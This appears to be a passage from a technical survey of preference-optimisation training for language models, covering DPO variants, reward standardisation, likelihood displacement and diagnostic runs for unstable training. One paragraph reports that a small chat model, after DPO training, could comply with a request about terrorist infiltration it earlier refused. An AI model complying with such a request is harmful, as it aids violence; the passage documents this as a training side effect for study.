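Before training, Fan and colleagues compute m for every pair and set the target ξ at a high percentile of those values, the 95th if a strong reward model chose the pairs and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. They reason that strong reward models can separate responses of similar quality, so the pairs they choose have smaller gaps. On four datasets this gave targets from 0.28 to 0.9. A target of 0.28 means that the rejected response's average log-probability should be 1.8 times the magnitude of the chosen one's, and a target of 0.9 means that it should be 19 times.

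On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO's length-corrected win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's across four setups. AlphaDPO, which adapts SimPO's target margin, scored 1.2 points higher than ξ-DPO in one setup and lower in the others. Moving the percentile from the 95th to the 90th lowered the win rate by about one point. The comparison has no error bars, and uncertainty on this benchmark is typically about 1.4 points, so the advantage over SimPO is believable but small.

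In their ablation on one Llama 3 setup, LeakyReLU gave a win rate of 57.5%, and a strict cut-off, with exactly zero gradient above the target, gave 57.2%. A plain squared error gave only 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before preference training. Pulling well-separated pairs back to the target evidently hurt performance badly. IPO also pulls these pairs back, which may partly explain its weak results.

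Bounding m doesn't make the gradients equal. Fan and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant during the update, so the gradient is divided by it. Suppose two pairs both have m = 0. In the first, both responses have an average log-probability of −1. In the second, both average −0.1, as predictable text such as code might. The denominators are 2 and 0.2, so the second pair's gradient coefficient is ten times as large. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the division can change how much each pair contributes to a batch. If a dataset mixes prose with code, the denominators would be worth plotting before training.

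### A learned scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues start from the idea that preferences are noisier on some prompts than on others. Their data come from HelpSteer3, in which annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response. The rating sets a target margin M, and a small network predicts a scale q for each prompt. They test two ways of combining these quantities, each inside the usual logistic loss:

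- Advantage-only: −log σ(βh/q − M)
- Whole-residual: −log σ((βh − M)/q)

Suppose M = 1 and q = 2. In the first version, βh has to reach 2 before the model passes the target. In the second, the target stays at 1, but the loss changes less sharply as βh moves away from it.

The network can only produce scales between ½ and 2, and the scales have a geometric mean of 1 across the training prompts. This prevents any prompt from gaining unlimited influence, but the scale can still have a large effect. In the whole-residual version with M = 1, the starting coefficient is 1.76β at q = ½ and 0.31β at q = 2, almost a sixfold difference.

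Most prompts have only one pair of responses, which is too little data to estimate a separate scale for each prompt, so the method pools information across prompts.

1. Divide the training prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups.
2. Compute βh for every pair with the pilot that did not train on its prompt.
3. Fit the network so that the scales, applied to these margins and targets, give a low loss. Prompts whose margins fall short of their targets tend to get a larger q.
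4. Freeze the network and train the final model.

A large q may come from disagreement between annotators, a difficult task or a poor pilot. Response length can also distort the scales. Khorasani and colleagues prove that two prompts with identical margins per token can get different scales only because response lengths vary more on one of them. Their preferred version therefore normalises by length both when fitting the scales and when training the final model.

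The table gives the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model against plain DPO, with a reward model as the judge. All variants use the annotators' ratings to set target margins.

| Variant | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Target margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| With learned scales | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| With length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| With both | 68.0% | 65.3% |

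On the larger set, learned scales alone add about one point and length normalisation alone adds about two, but together they add more than ten. The proof about length may explain why scales would work only after normalisation. However, each variant was trained only once, and the confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. On AlpacaEval, with a different judge, the full method scored 21.6%, the version without learned scales 17.8% and DPO 16.4%, which supports the same ranking.

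The baselines might have done better with more tuning. With the 8-billion-parameter model, β-DPO won only 9% of comparisons and produced responses more than twice as long as DPO's, which looks like a failed run. Khorasani and colleagues say they did not exhaustively retune the other methods. Their own method also needs five extra training runs for the pilots.

### Standardising scores in reinforcement learning

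Methods that learn directly from scores have a related problem, because a reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Standardisation subtracts a mean from each score and divides the result by a standard deviation. The main choice is whether to compute the mean and standard deviation from the responses to one prompt or from the whole batch.

Suppose two responses to one prompt score 8 and 9, and two responses to another score 1 and 2. Subtracting the batch mean of 5 makes both of the first prompt's scores positive and both of the second's negative, so training raises the probability of the response that scored 8 even though it was the worse of the two. Subtracting each prompt's own mean gives −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts. The reward difference between two responses to the same prompt is also unaffected by that prompt's average score.

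Deng and colleagues' experiments with DDPO suggest that standardising rewards per prompt matters for stability. DDPO uses per-prompt statistics when it has seen a prompt often enough, and batch statistics otherwise. With 45 prompts, training was stable, but it became unstable when they switched off per-prompt standardisation. With 100,000 prompts, DDPO failed. They think this was because it saw each prompt only about five times and so rarely had enough data for a per-prompt estimate.

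Dividing by a prompt's own standard deviation can magnify noise. Consider four responses to each of two prompts:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Standardised per prompt | Prompt mean, batch standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 0.07 | 1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 | 0.05, 0, 0, −0.05 |
| 6, 2, 2, −2 | 2.8 | 1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

If rewording a response typically changes its score by 0.1, the differences in the first row are noise. Per-prompt standardisation still gives them as much influence as the differences in the second row, which are 40 times as large. The last column subtracts each prompt's mean but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the noisy prompt has little influence. Setting a minimum for the per-prompt standard deviation has a similar effect. With a minimum of 1, the first row becomes 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 and the second doesn't change.

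An outlier causes the opposite problem by shrinking the differences between the other standardised scores. It can't produce an unlimited update, because no standardised score among n responses can exceed √(n − 1) in magnitude. But scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 span 2.7 units after standardisation, and adding a fifth response with a score of −30 shrinks that span to 0.23, so the model learns mostly to avoid the one terrible response.

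Rescaling can also slow learning, as it did when Razin and colleagues compressed the reward. With a KL penalty, dividing every reward by 3 has the same effect on the objective as tripling β, so β needs retuning whenever the reward scale changes.

### Passing scores through a sigmoid

PAR bounds the reward instead of standardising it. It subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies the logistic function:

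reward = σ(score − reference score)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of the reward difference is the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference. It barely rises once the new response scores 5 above the reference, so training does little to push the language model towards extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

The sigmoid also flattens at the lower end. If the model's responses to a hard prompt score 8 and 6 points below the reference response, their rewards are 0.0003 and 0.0025, so training barely favours the better one. Weaker reference responses avoid this, but they push good responses into the flat region at the top. The sigmoid also depends on the scale of the scores, so it needs a calibrated reward model.

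Standardising rewards after bounding them can undo the effect of the bound. If two responses to a prompt score 5 and 12 above the reference, their bounded rewards differ by less than 0.01, but standardising them per prompt turns them into −1 and 1, as it would the raw scores. A run that uses both steps needs to divide by the batch's standard deviation or set a minimum for the per-prompt one.

The most extreme bound discards the size of the difference and gives every correct ranking the same reward. PaTaRM, a reward model that is itself trained by reinforcement learning, trained less stably with a constant reward than with a graded one. Standardisation may be one reason. If seven of eight sampled judgements are correct, each correct one gets 0.4 and the wrong one gets −2.6, regardless of the size of the difference. If all eight are correct, they get zero and the prompt contributes nothing.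 A graded reward still distinguishes between correct judgements, so the signal changes less abruptly from one prompt to the next.

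## Monitoring a run, finding the cause of instability and correcting it

Calibrated scores, capped weights and finite targets prevent some problems before training starts, but others appear only during training. An outlier with a large weight, a batch of wrong labels and a learning rate that is too high can each make the loss jump, so finding the cause requires more detailed logs than the loss curve, and sometimes a few short extra runs.

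### What to log

The training code should log the gradient norm before clipping. If it clips at 1, the clipped norm is 1 whether the original was 1.1 or 1,000, so the clipped norm would have hidden the spikes that Rho found with uncapped weights.

The tails of the log-ratio margin h and the pair weight w matter more than their means. Suppose 60 pairs in a batch of 64 have h = 10 and the other four have h = −50. The mean is 6.25, which looks healthy, but with β = 0.1 and equal weights those four pairs supply about 20% of the gradient scale. Logging a few percentiles of h, such as the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th, would reveal them. For w, the useful quantities to log are the largest value and the effective number of pairs in each batch.

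Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, lists four reward metrics: the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin between them, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. None of these shows the spread, so logging the percentiles requires extra code. The margin can also rise while both responses become less likely, which makes a rising margin a less reliable sign of improvement than the documentation suggests. The chosen and rejected curves therefore need watching separately, on both training and held-out pairs.

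A long response can have a large gradient at an ordinary weight, so the weights don't fully show which pairs dominate. Liu and colleagues therefore track the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of each batch's gradient energy, which is the sum of the pairs' squared shares. In a batch of 64, the index is 1/64 if all pairs contribute equally and 1 if one pair contributes everything. Its inverse is an effective number of pairs based on gradients instead of weights. Computing a separate gradient for each pair is slow, so it makes sense to do this only every few hundred steps.

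KL is better measured on fresh samples from the model in training than on the dataset's chosen responses, because the model may have stopped writing responses like those. A judge can score the same samples to measure held-out quality. Quality and KL are also better than loss for comparing runs, because losses aren't comparable across values of β.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
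| The gradient norm spikes on single steps | A few pairs with large weights, wrong labels or very long responses | Rank the pairs in that batch by gradient |
| The gradient norm is high or rising on almost every batch | Learning rate too high, or weights that don't average 1 | Mean weight, then half the learning rate |
| The lower tail of h keeps falling while the median rises | Wrong labels, or hard pairs that conflict with the rest | Read the 50 pairs with the lowest h |
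| The effective number of pairs drops during the run | Weights that depend on the model's own margin | Freeze the weights at their starting values |
| h rises but the chosen response becomes less likely | Likelihood displacement | Held-out log-probabilities and sampled responses |
| The rejected log-probability collapses while the chosen one barely moves | Gradient imbalance, or rejected responses that are too easy | Gradient norms of the two responses |
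| KL climbs while held-out quality is flat or falling | Too many steps, or a few dominant pairs | Earlier checkpoints, then the concentration of the gradient |
| Every curve is smooth but the model behaves badly | Labels or reward differences that are consistently wrong | The reward-model checks, on the pairs with the most weight |

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In likelihood displacement, which Lambert calls preference displacement, the chosen response becomes less likely even as h rises. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the example of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", which can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". It also describes a more serious case from earlier research. Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist group could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO training, it could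 comply because probability had moved away from refusals in general.

The DPO loss does not prevent this because, as Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient also fades once the gap between the responses is large, so nothing pushes the chosen response's log-probability back up.

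Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when a training step lowers the chosen probability. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. For a small step on one pair,

change in log π(chosen) ∝ ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r

change in log π(rejected) ∝ g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²

Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their dot product is 1.2, so the chosen log-probability changes by −0.2 units and the rejected one by −2.8. The margin h grows by 2.6 even though the chosen response has become less likely. A pair's own update can make its chosen response less likely only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. Updates from other pairs can also lower the chosen response's probability.

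A DPO step never shrinks the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but it can shrink the difference between their probabilities, contrary to what Jian and colleagues say. If the chosen response in the example starts at 50% and the rejected one at 1%, the chosen response loses more probability than the rejected one. This is another reason to record log-probabilities.

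Several experiments show the effect. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF and recorded the average log-probability of each response:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Training does not normally last 1,000 epochs, so the size of these changes is a poor guide to an ordinary run, but their direction is common. When Jian and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log-probability of the chosen response rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that handles images and text, where the chosen response's implicit reward fell markedly after step 1,000. Stopping a run early may therefore avoid most of the problem.

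To see where the lost probability goes, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from the Qwen model and trained it on the five most likely correct answers and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the correct answers and lowered the incorrect ones as intended, but it also raised the omitted answer. If that answer is wrong, training has strengthened a mistake that appears in no pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses "squeezing" for a related pattern, in which both responses in a pair lose probability while outputs the model was already confident about gain it.

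Uneven weights can speed up displacement but don't create it. Multiplying a pair's loss by 12 makes both log-probabilities change 12 times as fast, in the same directions as before. If the chosen log-probability still falls with all weights set to 1, capping the weights won't fix it. Adding a loss for imitating the chosen responses is a more direct remedy, and TRL supports this as an extra term with its own weight. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, also propose this but warn that a strong imitation term pulls training away from learning preferences.

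### Unequal gradients on chosen and rejected responses

*AdaDPO* (2026) distinguishes displacement, which concerns the absolute probabilities of the two responses, from gradient imbalance, which concerns how fast those probabilities change relative to each other. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected probability is five times as large as the derivative with respect to the chosen probability. Yan and colleagues show that the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the derivative for the chosen response vanishes.

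These ratios overstate the imbalance in a real network because an optimiser adjusts parameters, not probabilities directly. The parameters determine logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If both responses are single tokens, a DPO step pushes the chosen logit up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected logit down, whatever their probabilities. Longer responses can still be imbalanced, because less likely tokens have larger gradients. A token with probability 0.9 has a logit gradient of length about 0.1, while one with probability 0.02 has a gradient of length about 1. This length can't exceed about 1.4 per token, so the gradient from the rejected response stays finite.

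Yan and colleagues tested their account on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, and probability moved to two responses that never appeared in the training pairs. The effect was milder when both responses in a pair started with a high probability (0.12) than when either started with a low one (0.02). This suggests that responses sampled from the model are safer than responses from elsewhere, and they say the same is true for full-sized language models.

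In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the imbalance in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their main method, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the chosen log-ratio by λ and the rejected one by 1 − λ, where λ is above ½ when the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, the method raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13.

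The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. If the two responses have log-probabilities of −100 and −120, λ is 0.55, so the method is nearly the same as DPO with half the β. A DPO run with half the β would show how much of the gain comes from the balancing. A simpler variant avoids this problem by increasing only the chosen response's gradient, by up to 30%, but it improved both scores by much less, to −0.21 and −2.55.

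Rebalancing can also cause instability. Another variant used a multiplier that could enlarge or shrink the chosen response's gradient, depending on which response was more likely under the model. Its validation loss sometimes jumped, and on SafeRLHF it ended up slightly worse than plain DPO. The log-probabilities of whole responses usually differ by much more than the limits Ma and colleagues set, so the multiplier probably switched from one limit to the other whenever the other response in a pair became more likely.

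Easy rejected responses may also continue to affect training long after the model has learned to avoid them. DPO's factor σ(−βh) should fade on such pairs, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, argue that it fades too slowly. When the model ranks a pair correctly with a probability of 90%, the factor is still a fifth of its starting value. They multiply the rejected term by a number that approaches zero as the response becomes very unlikely. They also track log-probabilities on held-out data to decide when to stop.

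### Wrong labels and high learning rates

A mislabelled pair usually appears in the lower tail of h, because the other pairs push its margin down. A correctly labelled but difficult pair can appear there too, so someone has to read the pair to tell which it is. The lower tail is of little use for finding mislabelled pairs early in the run, when all margins are close to zero.

Liu and colleagues handle such pairs automatically in CompassDPO. After 30% of the training steps, they pick out a few pairs with strongly negative margins and mix the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite label. If the opposite label has a share m, the gradient coefficient becomes

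β[σ(−βh) − m]

With βh = −2 and m = 0.3, the coefficient falls from 0.88β to 0.58β. TRL's label smoothing option works similarly but uses the same m for every pair, with a default of 0.

GPT-4.1 mini judged the results of training four models on safety preferences. The baselines included cDPO, which smooths every label equally, and Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy preferences.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
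|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 45.3% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 72.9% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 59.5% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

Equal smoothing did worse than plain DPO on three of the four models. CompassDPO did best throughout, but its lead over Dr.DPO was only 1.3 to 2.5 points. The results are therefore good evidence that handling unreliable pairs matters, but weaker evidence that the method must use the model's own margins.

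When the learning rate is too high, instability appears on nearly all batches and persists even when every pair has the same weight. A high learning rate and noisy labels can also cause instability together. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* reports a run whose gradient norm rose sharply late in training, and attributes the rise to several factors, including a learning rate five times that of another experiment and noisier preference pairs.

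### Four diagnostic runs

If the logs don't reveal the cause of the instability, four runs can narrow it down. Their order is inferred from the mechanism, not taken from a published protocol. Each run should start from the same checkpoint and use the same data order. Repeating the original run with another random seed also helps, by showing how much the results vary without any other change.

1. Set all weights to 1. If the original weights average 1, the overall size of the loss hardly changes. If the instability disappears, the weights are at least part of the cause. If it stays, skip the next run, because the trouble lies elsewhere.

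2. Shuffle the weights among the pairs. This keeps the same set of weights but breaks their connection with the reward differences. If the run is still unstable, uneven weights are enough to cause the problem and a cap should help. If it becomes stable, the trouble comes from the particular pairs that had large weights, perhaps because their labels are wrong. One shuffle can put a large weight on a bad pair by chance, so try several. Compare the held-out quality as well, because if shuffled weights do just as well, the reward differences aren't adding anything useful.

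3. Replay the batch before the spike. Load the last checkpoint before it, including the optimiser's state, and first compute the gradient norm on a few unrelated batches. If the norm is large on those too, an earlier update has already damaged the model, and the search should move back a few steps. If it is large only on the suspect batch, rank the pairs in that batch.

4. Halve the learning rate. This calms almost any unstable run, so it says little about the cause until the other runs have ruled some out. Give the slower run twice as many steps before comparing. If the spikes are gone and quality is good, the steps were too long. If it reaches the same poor result at half the speed, the cause is the data or the loss.

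In the replay, the gradient norm alone can give a misleading ranking, because two pairs with large gradients may cancel each other out. A better measure is each pair's share of the batch gradient:

share of pair i = g_i·G / ‖G‖²

g_i is the pair's gradient and G is the sum over the batch. The shares add up to 1, and a pair whose gradient opposes G has a negative share. Three factors make up each pair's gradient, and checking them for the top pairs helps explain their large shares. A large w suggests that the weighting rule is the cause. If σ(−βh) is close to 1, the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. If the gradient of h is large, the responses are probably very long or contain unlikely text. Repeating the update without the top pairs shows whether they caused the spike.

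If the weighted run is stable only at half the learning rate, but the equally weighted run is stable at the full rate, the outliers have lowered the highest stable rate. In that case, capping the weights may be better than lowering the learning rate, which would slow training on every pair.

### What Adam and clipping leave in place

Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. This cancels a constant factor but not a sudden change. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and jumps to 100 for a single step. With common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), the next update is 3.3 times the usual size, and momentum keeps moving the parameter in the same direction, by about 30 ordinary steps in total. The spike also raises Adam's estimate of the typical gradient, and this estimate falls slowly. After 50 steps, ordinary updates are a third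 of their usual size, and after 1,000 they are still below half. A spike can therefore appear in the logs as a jump followed by a long stretch of slow learning.

Clipping the batch gradient before the Adam step prevents most of this, but it doesn't change how much each pair contributes relative to the others. For example, a batch might contain seven pairs with weight 1 and one with weight 14, where the seven ordinary gradients all point in the same direction and the outlier's gradient is at right angles to them. The table shows the size of each part of the update.

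| Treatment | Ordinary pairs | Outlier | Outlier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 | 67% |
| Batch gradient clipped to norm 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 67% |
| Each pair capped at 2 | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| Each pair capped at 2, then the batch clipped to norm 1 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 22% |

Clipping alone also slows learning on the ordinary pairs. They contribute 0.45 to the update, but would contribute 1 without the outlier. Capping each pair's contribution changes the direction of the update.

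Results from reinforcement learning also suggest that gradient clipping alone isn't enough to keep training stable. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) trained a language model agent with PPO. Performance collapsed soon after its peak without clipping, and adding clipping only delayed the decline. Training stayed stable, with or without clipping, under a method that made smaller updates on batches with many unreliable samples.

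Capping each pair's gradient exactly requires computing the gradients separately, which takes a lot of compute. Capping w takes less and is often enough, but it misses pairs with long responses. Liu and colleagues limit the loss instead. They set a threshold at a high percentile of the losses in each batch and move larger losses part of the way towards it. If the threshold is treated as a constant, a pair whose loss moves 40% of the way keeps 60% of its gradient, so hard pairs still contribute to training.

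*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) limits how far each response can move between snapshots, much as *PRDP* does for images. This stops an outlier from dominating many updates in a row, but the outlier can still dominate the first update after a snapshot.

### A capped rejected term in robot training

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, provide a worked case of diagnosis and correction (this is a different Rho from the author of MADPO). They study how to steer robots with human preferences, and they needed a stable version of DPO to compare with their own method. The robot's controller is a diffusion model, which produces movements by removing noise. Diffusion-DPO replaces the log-probabilities with denoising errors:

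loss = −log σ(β(Δ_c + Δ_r))

Δ_c is how much the error on the preferred movement has fallen compared with the reference model, and Δ_r is how much the error on the rejected movement has risen. The plain loss was unstable when the model was repeatedly retrained on newly collected preferences. It could fall because the model became worse at reproducing rejected movements, without becoming better at reproducing preferred ones. *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes the same weakness in video generation.

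The main correction replaces Δ_r with min(Δ_r, 0.02) and adds a penalty on any increase beyond 0.02. The sigmoid probably wasn't enough because, with β = 1, a Δ_r of 0.02 lowers the gradient coefficient only from 0.5 to 0.495. The total margin would have to reach about 3, or 150 times the cap, to bring the coefficient down to 0.05. Until then, the plain loss would keep pushing the rejected error up, at almost full strength while the margin is near the cap.

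They also made several other changes:

- The previous round's model becomes both the starting point and the reference for each new round, so every round begins with a margin of zero.
- Buffers keep 40 preferred and 50 rejected movements, which training pairs at random.
- Clipping limits the gradient norm to 1.
- A moving average of the model's parameters smooths out single bad updates.

Rho and colleagues report that these changes together made DPO substantially more stable, but they don't test each one separately. The cap addresses the failure they identified, and the others are general precautions. The drawback of resetting the reference is that it no longer limits how far the model drifts from the original over many rounds. Even the stabilised version changed the robots' behaviour less than PrefPI did. The experiment used no reward weights, so it shows that an unbounded rejected term can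 destabilise DPO even without outliers in the reward differences.

### Learning rate, warm-up and batch size

A suitable learning rate depends heavily on the optimiser. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists AdamW, a variant of Adam, as the default for DPO training. The *dpo config* settings page for EasyDeL, another training library, gives a default learning rate of 0.000001. The SGD runs in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* used rates 500 to 1,000 times as high as EasyDeL's default: 0.0005 with batches of 24 pairs and 0.001 with batches of 32. TRL's example of switching to SGD also uses 0.000001, but a real run with SGD at that rate would probably produce hardly any learning.

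Recipes also differ for reasons unrelated to stability. For their own method, Rho and colleagues trained a large robot model using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005, 20 warm-up steps and batches of 12. That learning rate is 50 times EasyDeL's default, but their method imitates preferred movements rather than comparing them with rejected ones, and it updates only 14% of the model's parameters. For a weighted language-model run, it is safer to start near the library's default with equal weights and raise the learning rate until the gradient norm becomes erratic. The next step is to return to the last stable learning rate, switch on the weighting and check the norm again.

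Warm-up increases the learning rate gradually over the first steps. It is especially useful with uneven weights, because every pair starts at h = 0, where the curvature of its loss is highest. Adam adds to the risk, since its first update moves nearly every parameter by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. If outliers dominate the first batch, they determine the direction of that step. With a linear warm-up of 20 steps, the first update is a twentieth of its full size. Warm-up does not reduce the effect of outliers that appear after it ends.

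Larger batches make the mixture of pairs more consistent from one batch to the next. If one pair in 16 is an outlier, a batch of 64 contains 4 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A batch of 256 contains 16, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so the relative variation is half as large. If memory is short, adding up the gradients of several small batches before each update has the same effect. But the outliers' average share of the weight stays the same, so the model still follows them, with less variation between updates.
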